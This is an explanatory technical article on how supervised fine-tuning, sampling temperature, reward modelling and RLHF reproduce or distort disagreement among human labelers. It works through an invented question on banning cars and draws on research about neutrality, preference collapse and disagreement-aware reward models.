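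These scores are hard to interpret on their own, since even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. The judge was also one of the models that scored best. OpenAI checked its grading against the reference answers, but those follow the Model Spec, so the test measures how closely answers match OpenAI's idea of objectivity, which other people may not share. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, the large American user study, found that default answers from GPT and three other models leaned liberal.

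OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most people aren't asking ChatGPT about politics, so we can't infer much from this estimate about how often its political answers are biased. If one response in a thousand concerned politics, nearly a tenth of the political answers could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01 percent.

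A more basic limitation is that the test gives no credit for correctly reporting how opinion is split. A reply that only calls the car ban debated and gives each side two sentences would probably do well on all five measures, none of which specifically checks whether figures for the split are right. OpenAI also excluded behavior tied to web search, which is how a model would most likely find a recent poll.

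Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, gives a model matching requests from opposite political sides and has a judge model check whether it helps both equally well. This can detect a model that writes a strong essay for one party and a weak one for the other, which a judge might miss if it were given only one of the essays. But a model could be perfectly even-handed by this measure without having learned how many people are on each side, or without reporting it.

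### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no test could certify a model as fully neutral, because full neutrality is impossible. There is no neutral point between left and right, since moderate views are political positions too. The ideal of neutrality favors certain values, such as tolerance and civility. Staying silent tends to benefit whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can verify neutrality, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hard to know.

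Training data and labelers have biases, and a model that samples its answers at random may be neutral on average but biased in a particular reply.

Neutrality also probably isn't what everyone wants. It respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, and it suits a product that serves a broad public. But many people prefer a model that shares their views, and including every viewpoint may mean including unreliable information.

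Neutrality is still worth trying for, and Fisher and colleagues think so too. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four of these apply to a single answer. The replies to the car question below are invented, but the advantages and drawbacks come from Fisher and colleagues' discussion.

| Approach | A reply to the car question | Advantage | Cost |
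|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't answer that." | Clear, and favors neither side | Frustrates users and may withhold information they need |
| Avoidance | "The center was built before cars existed." | Gives the user something | May confuse her, or seem to hint at an answer |
| Reasonable pluralism | The case for the ban and the case against it | Covers the range of views | Long, can make weak views look strong, and someone must decide which views are reasonable |
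| Output transparency | "Yes. This answer leans toward supporters of the ban." | Lets the user allow for the bias | The bias is still there |

The stock phrase avoids the question if no arguments follow it, but adding a few sentences for each side makes the answer a limited form of reasonable pluralism.

The other four approaches apply to whole systems. A developer can make the model give everyone essentially the same answer, wherever they live. She can instead match the model's answers to each user's politics, but the model would then answer yes to supporters of the ban and no to opponents, and OpenAI's 2026 rules discourage this unless the user asks for it. She can also publish a description of the model's overall bias. Finally, a society can rely on many models with different leanings, which works only if people consult more than one.

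Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes a definition that developers could measure. He would survey people on each side of an issue and ask whether an answer fairly includes their view, given that it may include others. For an answer a, let pᵢ(a) be the share of side i that says yes. The best answer is the one for which these shares are equal and as high as possible:

p₁(a) = p₂(a) = … = pₖ(a), with the common value as large as possible

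He calls this maximum equal approval. Suppose that 85 percent of the ban's supporters and 20 percent of its opponents consider a plain yes fair to them. A bare statement that the question is debated gets 40 percent from each side, and an answer that makes both cases properly gets 70 percent from each. The last answer wins. Unlike a rule that only forbids taking sides, Stray's standard penalizes the empty stock phrase, because people don't find their reasons in it. (In a real survey the shares would almost never be exactly equal, so a developer would have to allow a small gap or choose the answer whose least satisfied side approves most.)

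Surveying people about every answer would be impractical, so Stray suggests training a model to predict each side's approval of an answer. Those predictions would guide another model's answers, much as a reward model's scores do now. The predicting model would have to output a separate prediction for each side, whereas an ordinary reward model outputs a single score.

He considers and rejects a simpler standard, that a model should never change anyone's political opinion. Developers could train for that, but the training would reward the model for hiding good arguments, or even for lying, whenever the facts might persuade someone. Under maximum equal approval, an answer may be very persuasive, as long as both sides think it is fair to them.

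One difficulty with the proposal is that people tend to see even careful, balanced reporting on bitterly contested subjects as biased against them. Stray guesses that the best possible answer on whether the war in Gaza was a genocide might win only 20 percent approval from each side. He generated three answers to that question with a small Llama model and expected the one with arguments for and against to do best, but he didn't survey anyone to check. Someone also has to decide what the sides are. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have serious consequences for many people, but that leaves hard cases near the cutoff.

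Stray's standard also conflicts with OpenAI's 2025 rule that a view should get more space if more people accept it and the evidence supports it. Stray gives every significant side equal standing, whatever its size, because he thinks people deserve equal respect even when their ideas don't. If 95 percent of residents supported the car ban, OpenAI's rule would give the opponents a small part of the answer, at least if the evidence was also against them. Stray's standard would require the answer to satisfy the same share of opponents as of supporters.

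An answer could meet Stray's standard and still report how opinion is divided. It might present both cases in full and then add that 95 percent of residents support the ban. A developer could survey people on both sides about versions with and without that last sentence, to learn whether opponents still feel fairly represented after reading how few they are.

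## Learning from written answers and sampling one of them

If the company drops the neutrality rule and lets its ten labelers write what they think about the car question, it gets six answers for closing the center and four against. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate all ten. Developers measure how badly the model fits the examples with a number called the loss, and they adjust the parameters to make it smaller. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the example answers a high probability:

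loss for one answer = −log(probability the model gives that answer)

To keep the arithmetic simple, let every answer begin with "Yes" or "No", and let q be the probability that the model gives to "Yes". The average loss on that first word is

L(q) = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, this comes to 0.984 if q is 0.9, 0.693 if q is 0.5, and 0.673 if q is 0.6, which is the minimum. A model with q near 1 fits the six yes answers better than a model with q at 0.6, but it fits the four no answers so much worse that its average loss is higher.

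*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) gives the size of each adjustment. A yes example raises the model's score for "Yes" in proportion to 1 − q, and a no example lowers it in proportion to q. When q reaches 0.6, the six yes examples push the score up by 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 and the four no examples push it down by 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so on average it stops moving.

Training therefore averages the probabilities of the answers. The model learns to produce an answer in favor 60 percent of the time and an answer against 40 percent of the time, and each one reads as if a single labeler who had made up her mind wrote it. It doesn't learn to blend the opinions into a compromise that none of the ten labelers wrote, such as a proposal to ban cars only at weekends.

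The model doesn't learn to write "six of ten of us said yes", because no labeler saw the other nine answers, so no example contains that sentence. The loss also penalizes such a summary. If the model gave it a probability of 10 percent, that would leave 54 percent for yes and 36 percent for no, and the average loss would rise by about 0.105. A developer who wants the model to state proportions in words has to train it on different examples.

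### Whether the model learns the right share

*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) describes a method that picks one annotator at random for each item and trains the model on that person's label. On average, the loss is the same as if the model had trained on everyone's labels, so it doesn't need all ten votes at once.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this idea on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by many people. They measured each model's cross-entropy against the full set of human votes, which is lower when the model's probabilities are closer to the vote shares. Cross-entropy was 0.510 after training on the vote shares, 0.505 after training on one random vote redrawn on every pass through the data, and 0.728 after training on the majority label alone. The three models were nearly equally accurate, at 85.7 percent for the majority-trained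 model and about 87 percent for the other two, so a developer who checked only accuracy would hardly notice that the majority-trained model matched the human votes less closely.

However, the score worsened to 0.669 when the researchers kept the same random vote for 50 passes before drawing another. A company that buys one label per item is in a similar position, because it has no second vote to draw. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) also points out that modern classifiers already output a probability for every label, so developers don't have to reduce the votes to one. These experiments used pictures, which people often label differently because an image is blurry. The arithmetic is the same for opinions, but the scores would probably differ.

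How developers average the loss can also distort the share. Suppose the six yes answers have 300 tokens each and the four no answers have 50. If a developer averages the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, the first word of a yes answer gets a weight of 1/300 and the first word of a no answer gets 1/50. The best fit for "Yes" then falls from 60 percent to 20 percent because the no answers are shorter. Giving every token the same weight avoids this.

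### Temperature

When a user asks about the car ban, the model draws its reply one token at a time. The probability of a complete reply is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities before each draw. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the share of yes at temperature T is

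0.6^(1/T) / (0.6^(1/T) + 0.4^(1/T))

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower temperature favors the more likely tokens, and in the limit of 0 the model always picks the most likely token (*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, 2026). The table applies the formula to the car question and to a question on which only 5 percent of the labelers dissent.

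| Temperature | Share of yes replies, 60–40 split | Share of minority replies, 95–5 split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 0.00004% |
| Likeliest token every time | 100% | 0% |

A developer who lowers the sampling temperature to get more reliable replies also removes minority answers, and the rarest disappear long before the more common ones.

The rest of the reply depends on the first word. In the examples, text after "Yes" always argues for the ban, so once the model has drawn "Yes", it gives a high probability to words about clean air and a low one to a paragraph about struggling shops. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) measured how often models open with "yes" or "no" when asked yes-or-no questions with factual answers. GPT-4 did so 95.67 percent of the time and ChatGPT 98.40 percent, and the explanation then had to fit that answer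 even when the answer was wrong.

Those models are old, and many newer ones write out their reasoning first, so the token that decides the answer can come before the stated verdict. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model work through simple sums and give its verdict on the last line. On average, its preference for yes or no had settled 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared. The model always chose its most likely token, and the sums had correct answers, so the result may not apply when a model samples its answer to a question of opinion.

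*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) looked for such turning points in GPT-3.5 by drawing many alternative continuations at each token of a reply. For example, the model names Queen Elizabeth as the British head of state after writing that the current year is 2021, but King Charles after writing 2024. Some turning points were less obvious, including punctuation marks.

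### Why real answers are less tidy

The formula for temperature works neatly for the car question only because every answer starts with "Yes" or "No". Real labelers start their answers in many ways. Suppose two of the six supporters begin with "Yes", two with "Closing" and two with "Cities", while all four opponents begin with "No". At temperature 1, the model still produces an answer in favor 60 percent of the time. But "No" is now the most likely first token, with probability 0.4, against 0.2 for each of the others. The share of answers in favor falls to 43 percent at temperature 0.5 and to 9 percent at 0.2. A model that always takes the most likely token gives only the minority view, against the ban, because the opponents happened to use the same first word.

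The same thing happens with facts. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, describe a question whose answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave the correct answer a total probability of about 50 percent, but divided it among openings such as "Saint" and "St", none of which had more than 24.4 percent. The opening of a wrong answer had 31.2 percent, so the model chose it. The effect was strongest in small models and base models. Large models trained to follow instructions had usually settled on one wording already. In the instruction-trained models tested, only about 3 to 10 percent of wrong answers were cases in which the first token missed a well-supported correct answer.

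Lowering the temperature also differs from favoring the likeliest complete answers, as Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Suppose the model gives each of the ten labelers' complete texts a probability of 10 percent. Squaring and rescaling these equal probabilities would leave the split at 60–40. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each token instead, so if the answers open with "Yes" or "No", the split becomes 69–31. Lowering the temperature can also shift the split less than squaring the probabilities of complete answers does. In a small example in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), a temperature of 0.5 leaves 30.8 percent of replies starting with a token whose continuations are uncertain, while squaring the probabilities of complete answers leaves 21.3 percent.

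### What a user sees and what an auditor can measure

Even at temperature 1, a user who asks once sees only one side. Two users who ask separately will get opposing answers 48 percent of the time, but they won't know unless they compare them.

Asking the model about its choice afterwards doesn't help much. Its first reply is now part of the text it continues from, so it will probably defend that reply. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a guessing game in which a model, asked later which number it picked, answers 7. This doesn't show that it had picked 7 beforehand, because the number may have arisen only when the model sampled the token. Similarly, a yes on the car ban isn't evidence that the model had a settled opinion before it replied.

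An auditor can measure the spread by asking the same question many times, each time in a new conversation, and sorting the replies into yes, no and neither. The standard error shrinks as the number of replies grows, just as it does with more labelers. With 1,000 replies, it is about 1.5 percentage points for a 60 percent share, and collecting those replies costs far less than hiring 1,000 people.

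The auditor needs to know the temperature, because a 69–31 count could come from a 69–31 split at temperature 1 or a 60–40 split at 0.5. If the answers diverge at a single token, she can recover the original split by raising the observed odds to the power T. For example, odds of 2.25 at temperature 0.5 become 1.5, which is 60–40. She can't do this if the model always picks the most likely token, because every reply will be the same. She should also try several wordings of the question, since a simple rewording can change a model's stance. Even then, her count describes the model's replies, not the public's opinions.

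### Several rankings inside one model

Repeated sampling can show more than a single percentage. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models choose repeatedly between pairs from lists of 50 items. The models had to say which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, or which person a runaway car should sacrifice. The last question came from the Moral Machine, an earlier experiment that put such dilemmas to people. The researchers varied the prompt wording and showed every pair in both orders.

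If a model has one ranking with some random noise, and it usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

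Chawla and colleagues suggest that each language model mixes several internally consistent rankings. Their statistical model draws one ranking at random for each choice. It then applies the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for turning the difference between two scores into the probability of a preference, with some allowance for random choices at even odds. The mixture usually predicted choices on unseen pairs as well as or better than a single ranking did.

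They also fitted the mixture to people's choices in the Moral Machine and found three patterns. The largest, with 59 percent of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. The second, with 26 percent, protected law-abiding and high-status people such as doctors and executives, and the third had the remaining 15 percent. Gemma 4 31B had only one pattern, similar to the largest human one. The model might look well aligned with people if only average rankings were compared, even though it lacks the pattern behind 26 percent of human choices. The study didn't examine any model's training, so it doesn't show how this happened.

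The number of patterns isn't a reliable count of the opinions in a model. Describing OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations took nearly five rankings, although populations are a matter of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two of its patterns and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion. On the Moral Machine, DeepSeek's estimate of 4.89 patterns is close to the method's maximum of five, and the method was least accurate with five patterns in tests on artificial data. The consistency test also rejected a single ranking for Gemma 4 31B, even though the mixture found only one, so something other than multiple rankings must explain some of the inconsistency.

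### Keeping several answers per prompt

Most fine-tuning data has one answer for each prompt, so whichever answer the developer happens to keep represents all the others. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, studied multi-response training, which keeps K answers for each prompt and averages their losses. If the company keeps two of its ten answers at random, both sides appear 53 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent if it keeps four.

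Amin and colleagues fine-tuned seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on instructions with up to 16 randomly chosen answers each, then measured the loss on reference answers that the models hadn't seen. The loss fell steadily for every model as the number of answers per instruction rose. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 1.556 with one answer to 1.441 with 16, so a typical token in an unseen answer became about 12 percent more probable.

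More answers help only up to a point. With N prompts, the variance of the average loss, a measure of how much it depends on which examples the developer happened to collect, is

V(prompts)/N + V(answers)/(N × K)

V(prompts) is the variation between prompts, and V(answers) is the variation between answers to the same prompt. Raising K, the number of answers per prompt, shrinks only the V(answers) term. For a fixed budget, the best K is √[(V(answers) / V(prompts)) × (cost of a prompt / cost of an answer)]. If a prompt costs ten times as much as an answer, the best K is about three for a set of programming problems and about one for a set of dialogues.

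Those costs are realistic when a model generates the answers cheaply. If people write the answers and each costs as much as a new prompt, the formula gives about one answer per prompt, or fewer, for all four datasets that Amin and colleagues examined. But the formula minimizes noise in the loss across the whole dataset, so a developer who cares about how answers split on particular questions still needs many answers to each.

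Which answers are kept matters as much as how many. Random selection preserves the pool's proportions on average. Keeping the answers that a reward model scores highest distorts them, and a larger pool can make the distortion worse. If the reward model scores yes answers to the car question higher, the top four of the ten will all be yes. In the experiments, keeping only the top-scoring answer raised the reward but gave a worse fit to unseen answers (1.602 against 1.556) and less varied replies. Reinforcement learning also favors high-scoring answers and can make the split more lopsided in a similar way.

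Random selection didn't make replies more varied either. On a scale where higher means more diverse, Llama's replies scored 0.301 after training on one answer per prompt and 0.287 after training on 16. The model did become better at predicting the range of reference answers, and its replies came slightly closer to covering them. Models had generated the pools of answers, so the experiments don't test whether the method preserves disagreement between people. If every answer in a pool is a paragraph calling the car ban debated, keeping 16 of them gives the model only that kind of answer to learn from.

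A company with one answer per prompt may already have some of the benefit, because users ask the same thing in many ways. Amin and colleagues found almost the same loss with four answers to one prompt (1.622) as with four rewordings of the prompt that each had a distinct answer (1.616). The loss with a single prompt and a single answer was 1.691. Rewordings with near-duplicate answers reached 1.630, so about four fifths of the improvement from rewording came without any real variety in the answers.

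## Turning divided votes into a single score and optimizing it

Fine-tuning on all ten labelers' answers gives the model a 60 percent chance of arguing for the car ban. The next stages of training start from that model and change this probability again. The company shows the ten labelers one answer for the ban and one against it, and six prefer the answer for the ban. A reward model then has to convert their votes into two scores, one for each answer.

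Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model to connect scores with votes. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. Turning the formula around gives the gap that fits a known vote:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

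For a six-to-four vote, the gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. A reward model trained on all ten votes should learn this gap, because its loss is the same cross-entropy as in fine-tuning and is lowest when the predicted probability of preferring the majority answer is 60 percent.

If the company keeps only the majority's choice, it in effect trains the reward model to treat a six-to-four vote as unanimous. The loss becomes −log P, which has no minimum because it keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. A gap of 2 fits the label better than 0.405 does, and a gap of 5, which means a probability of 99.3 percent, fits better still. The gap stops growing only because the developer ends training, penalizes large scores or has other examples that reduce it.

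Even when the reward model's gap is correct, it could reflect either disagreement or uncertainty. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone shares one score for each answer and that votes differ because of random noise. A gap of 0.405 fits a group of six firm supporters and four firm opponents, but it equally fits ten people who can barely tell the answers apart and each pick yes 60 percent of the time.

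### What optimization does to a small lead

If nothing holds reinforcement learning back, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring answer every time, however small its lead. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the example of a 51–49 vote, after which the model would give only the answer that the 51 percent preferred. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model that training started from, and maximize

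average score − β × KL(new model, reference model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that does best on this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × exp(score / β)

This is because the objective equals a constant minus β × KL(new model, T), where T is this target distribution, so it is highest when the new model matches T. Direct preference optimization has the same target but doesn't use a separate reward model.

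With two answers, optimization multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(gap/β). For the car question, the gap is 0.405 and exp(0.405) is 1.5, so the multiplier is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. If the reference model gives each answer equal probability, β = 1 reproduces the labelers' 60–40 split. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the trained model answers yes about 98 percent of the time.

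| β | Starting from 50% yes | Starting from 60% yes | Starting from 1% yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 77% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 92% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99% | 37% |

From an even start, β has the same effect as temperature on a 60–40 split, since both set the exponent on the odds. A developer can reset the temperature to 1 at any time, but the effect of β stays in the model's parameters. The two effects also compound. If the answers differ at the first word, training with β = 0.5 and then sampling at temperature 0.5 turns an even start into 84 percent yes.

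Starting from 60 percent yes is more realistic, because fine-tuning on the ten written answers produces that share. The same labelers' opinions then count twice, once through the answers they wrote and once through the answers they preferred, so yes rises to 69 percent even at β = 1.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling both β and every score leaves the target unchanged. If majority labels have pushed the gap on the car question to 5, a model that started at 50–50 answers yes 99.3 percent of the time at β = 1. Xiao and colleagues point out that β can compensate for a reward model whose scores are off. A β of about 12 would bring the split back to 60–40, but it would also apply to every other question, including those on which all ten labelers agreed.

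These percentages describe the result of training to convergence, and developers usually stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the distortion, but it doesn't correct the training target.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a model practically stops giving one side's answer. A small β can cause this, but they emphasize a lopsided reference model more, because it can cause collapse even at β = 1 with a perfect reward model. In the last column of the table, for example, six in ten labelers favor the ban, but a model that starts at 1 percent yes only reaches 1.5 percent, so it almost never gives the majority's answer. Replacing KL with another measure from the same mathematical family doesn't remove the problem.

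Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided reference models are by having Llama-2-7B write two replies to each prompt and comparing the replies' probabilities. One reply usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may be the reason, since each extra token lowers a reply's probability. A 300-token reply is usually far less probable than a 50-token one.

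That makes the experiment weak evidence about opinions. The extreme ratios are between individual texts, and a model can have thousands of ways to write a long argument for the ban, each extremely improbable, that together make up 60 percent of its replies. Counting sampled replies by the side they take would better test whether an opinion has collapsed.

The correction that Xiao and colleagues propose is called preference matching. It drops the reference model and maximizes the average of

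score − log(probability of the answer)

The average of the second term is the model's entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more answers. The best model now gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(score). On the car question, the odds are 1.5 to 1, or 60–40, whatever probabilities the model started with. Xiao and colleagues prove that this term is essentially the only one of its kind that reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly.

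In practice, models trained with the first version of the method wrote gibberish. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model trained only on real sentences may not score them low enough. Perplexity measures how improbable a model's text is per token, and natural text scores low. One small model, OPT-1.3B, had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training. Another model produced a reply that was mostly the word "thank" repeated. The revised method applies the entropy term only to answers to which the reference model assigns a high enough probability, and keeps the ordinary penalty for the rest.

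On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the revised method cut the average divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. That is still a large mismatch, since a model that always said yes to the car question would have a divergence of only 0.51 if the reward model favored yes 60–40. Average reply length also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 even though the method was designed to reward it.

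Preference matching also operates on individual texts, and many texts can express the same opinion. Suppose the model knows six good ways to argue for the ban and one way to argue against it, and each of the six has a score 0.405 higher than the seventh. Each argument for the ban then has 1.5 times the weight of the argument against it, so the six together have a weight of 6 × 1.5 = 9, against 1. Each one wins only 60–40 against the opposing argument, but the user reads an argument for the ban nine times in ten. To reproduce the labelers' proportions, a developer has to group answers by position before matching preferences.

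### Hidden context and the third option

A labeler's choice can depend on things that aren't inputs to the reward model, such as her income, her reading of the guidelines or whether she can walk far. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. They asked what a reward model learns when it is trained on pooled comparisons from people whose hidden context differs.

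The result is a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the answers it could face. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, provided that the reward model can assign any score to any answer and is trained on unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often.

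With only two answers, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, no matter how much each side cares. Suppose the car ban gives each of its six supporters 1 point of benefit and does 5 points of harm to each of its four opponents, who cannot walk far. The total is 6 − 20 = −14, so the ban does more harm than good, but it still wins six to four. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The few students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain.

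A better algorithm can't fix this if it learns only from comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons don't always reveal which answer has the higher average benefit, because a vote doesn't record how strongly anyone feels. They don't conclude that intense feelings should always win, since a system that catered to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

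Adding a third answer can reverse the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the company adds an answer that recommends building more parking in the center. The six supporters rank the ban first, leaving things alone second, and more parking last. The four opponents rank leaving things alone first, more parking second, and the ban last.

| Answer | Against the ban | Against no change | Against more parking | Average |
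|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Change nothing | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Build more parking | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The ban beats each of the others six to four, but changing nothing has the highest average because all ten labelers prefer it to more parking. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these votes gives the ban only a 42 percent chance of beating no change, although 60 percent of the labelers prefer it. If the model starts out equally likely to recommend each option, optimizing it at β = 0.1 would make it recommend changing nothing about 95 percent of the time. Including the parking proposal, which no labeler ranks first, therefore switches the model's answer on the ban from yes to no.

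The outcome therefore depends on which answers the company compares, usually drafts written by a model. Averaging also gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences, a well-known weakness of the Borda count. If the ban's six supporters pretended to prefer more parking to no change, the average for no change would drop to 40 percent and the ban would win.

### What reward models learn from divided votes

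Zhang and colleagues also tested how reward models handle the diverging pairs they had counted in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each dataset, they trained one Bradley–Terry model on majority labels and another on every individual vote, both built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured how strongly each model preferred one response over the other on 500 pairs it hadn't seen.

| Type of MultiPref pair | Majority labels | All votes |
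|---|---|---|
| Labelers agreed on the better answer | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Labelers diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 |

The reward model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident on the divided pairs than on the agreed ones. Training on every vote made the model less confident overall, but its confidence hardly differed between the two groups. Both models were less confident when most labelers had called the answers tied, at about 0.66 and 0.58 respectively. They had learned something about when two answers are similarly good, but not about when one person loves an answer that another dislikes.

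Keeping the votes is still worthwhile because it shrinks the average score gap between answers, but optimization can undo the benefit. For example, a probability of 0.663 corresponds to a gap of 0.68. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, optimizing with β = 0.1 turns that gap into a 99.9 percent chance of giving the favored one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap could predict that people would disagree. They measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more likely to be divided than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, the model with majority labels scored 0.458 and the one with all votes scored 0.438, both worse than guessing.

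### Scores with a spread

One remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer. In a mean-and-variance reward model, the score of an answer follows a bell curve with a mean μ, for how much people like it on average, and a standard deviation σ, for how much they differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the predicted vote as

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A six-to-four vote requires the fraction inside the brackets to be 0.253. That could mean a small difference in quality with little spread, or a larger difference with a lot of spread.

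Zhang and colleagues improved on this by taking into account how strongly labelers preferred one response. A difference of less than 0.5 between two scores counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The reward model learns to predict how the votes divide among these labels. It flags a pair as divided when the spreads of the two scores are large compared with the difference between their means.

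This raised the AUROC on MultiPref from 0.458 to 0.615, and the model picked the answer that labelers preferred about as often as before (66.4 percent of the time, against 66.3). The earlier method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and how strongly labelers prefer an answer, reached 0.549 on the same data and picked the preferred answer only 53.3 percent of the time. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the full distribution of scores from 1 to 5 had the highest AUROC, 0.648.

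A detector with an AUROC of 0.615 does better than chance, but it is weak. Labelers strongly disagreed on only 11 percent of MultiPref's pairs, so most of the pairs it flagged would probably be false alarms. A developer could use it to decide where to buy more labels, but it is too unreliable for telling users that people are divided.

One difficulty is that comparisons don't fix the scale of the spread, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this with two extra labels per answer, called anchors, which record whether it clears a low and a high threshold of quality. If "acceptable" starts at 1 and "good" at 2, an answer that 84 percent of people find at least acceptable and 50 percent find good has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation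 of 1. If only 69 percent find it at least acceptable and 50 percent still find it good, the mean stays at 2 but the standard deviation rises to 2, because more people rate it very low.

That would be a good way to measure disagreement if many people supplied the anchor labels. Most existing datasets lack anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues got them from another reward model, Skywork, or from DeepSeek models acting as judges. The spread therefore depends partly on how hard it is to predict a single model's grade, which may have little to do with how people differ.

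The anchors improved scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. A small Llama model trained on MultiPref's vote shares scored 71.7 percent. A version with a spread but no anchors scored 73.2 percent, and one with Skywork's anchors scored 82.1 percent. Some of that last gain may come from Skywork's information about which answers are good, which the other two versions didn't receive. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the version with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored slightly lower than the ordinary model (58.2 percent against 59.3).

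### Choosing the less divisive answer

Once a score has a spread, a developer can penalize answers that divide people. Suppose ten labelers rate two replies to the car question out of 10. The plain yes gets 9 from each of six supporters and 2 from each of four opponents, for an average of 6.2. The paragraph that calls the question debated gets 6 from everyone. A system that maximizes the average picks the plain yes, while one that gives enough weight to the lowest ratings picks the paragraph.

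Avoiding divisive answers can be the right policy. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without labeling which was which. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25 percent of these prompts. For a model that predicted a distribution of scores and judged each answer by the bottom of that distribution, the figure was 13 percent. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

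Fang and colleagues also got better results by giving each answer a score near the bottom of its predicted range. When they used these cautious scores to choose among several answers from a small Llama model, a separate, stronger reward model rated the chosen answers more highly. Their anchored models also performed better in reinforcement learning, where the unanchored version soon began to reward flawed answers. No people rated the answers in either test.

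Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, apply the same idea without any retraining. DARC, short for disagreement-aware alignment via risk-constrained decoding, takes a fixed pool of answers to a prompt and several ratings of each. It picks the answer with the highest value of

−(1/k) × ln(average of exp(−k × rating))

The number k sets how much low ratings count. As k approaches zero, an answer's value becomes its ordinary average rating, and the plain yes has the higher value. At k = 1, the plain yes has a value of 2.9 and the paragraph has a value of 6. Another version, DARC-ε, first finds the answers with values close to the best, then picks the one whose ratings vary least.

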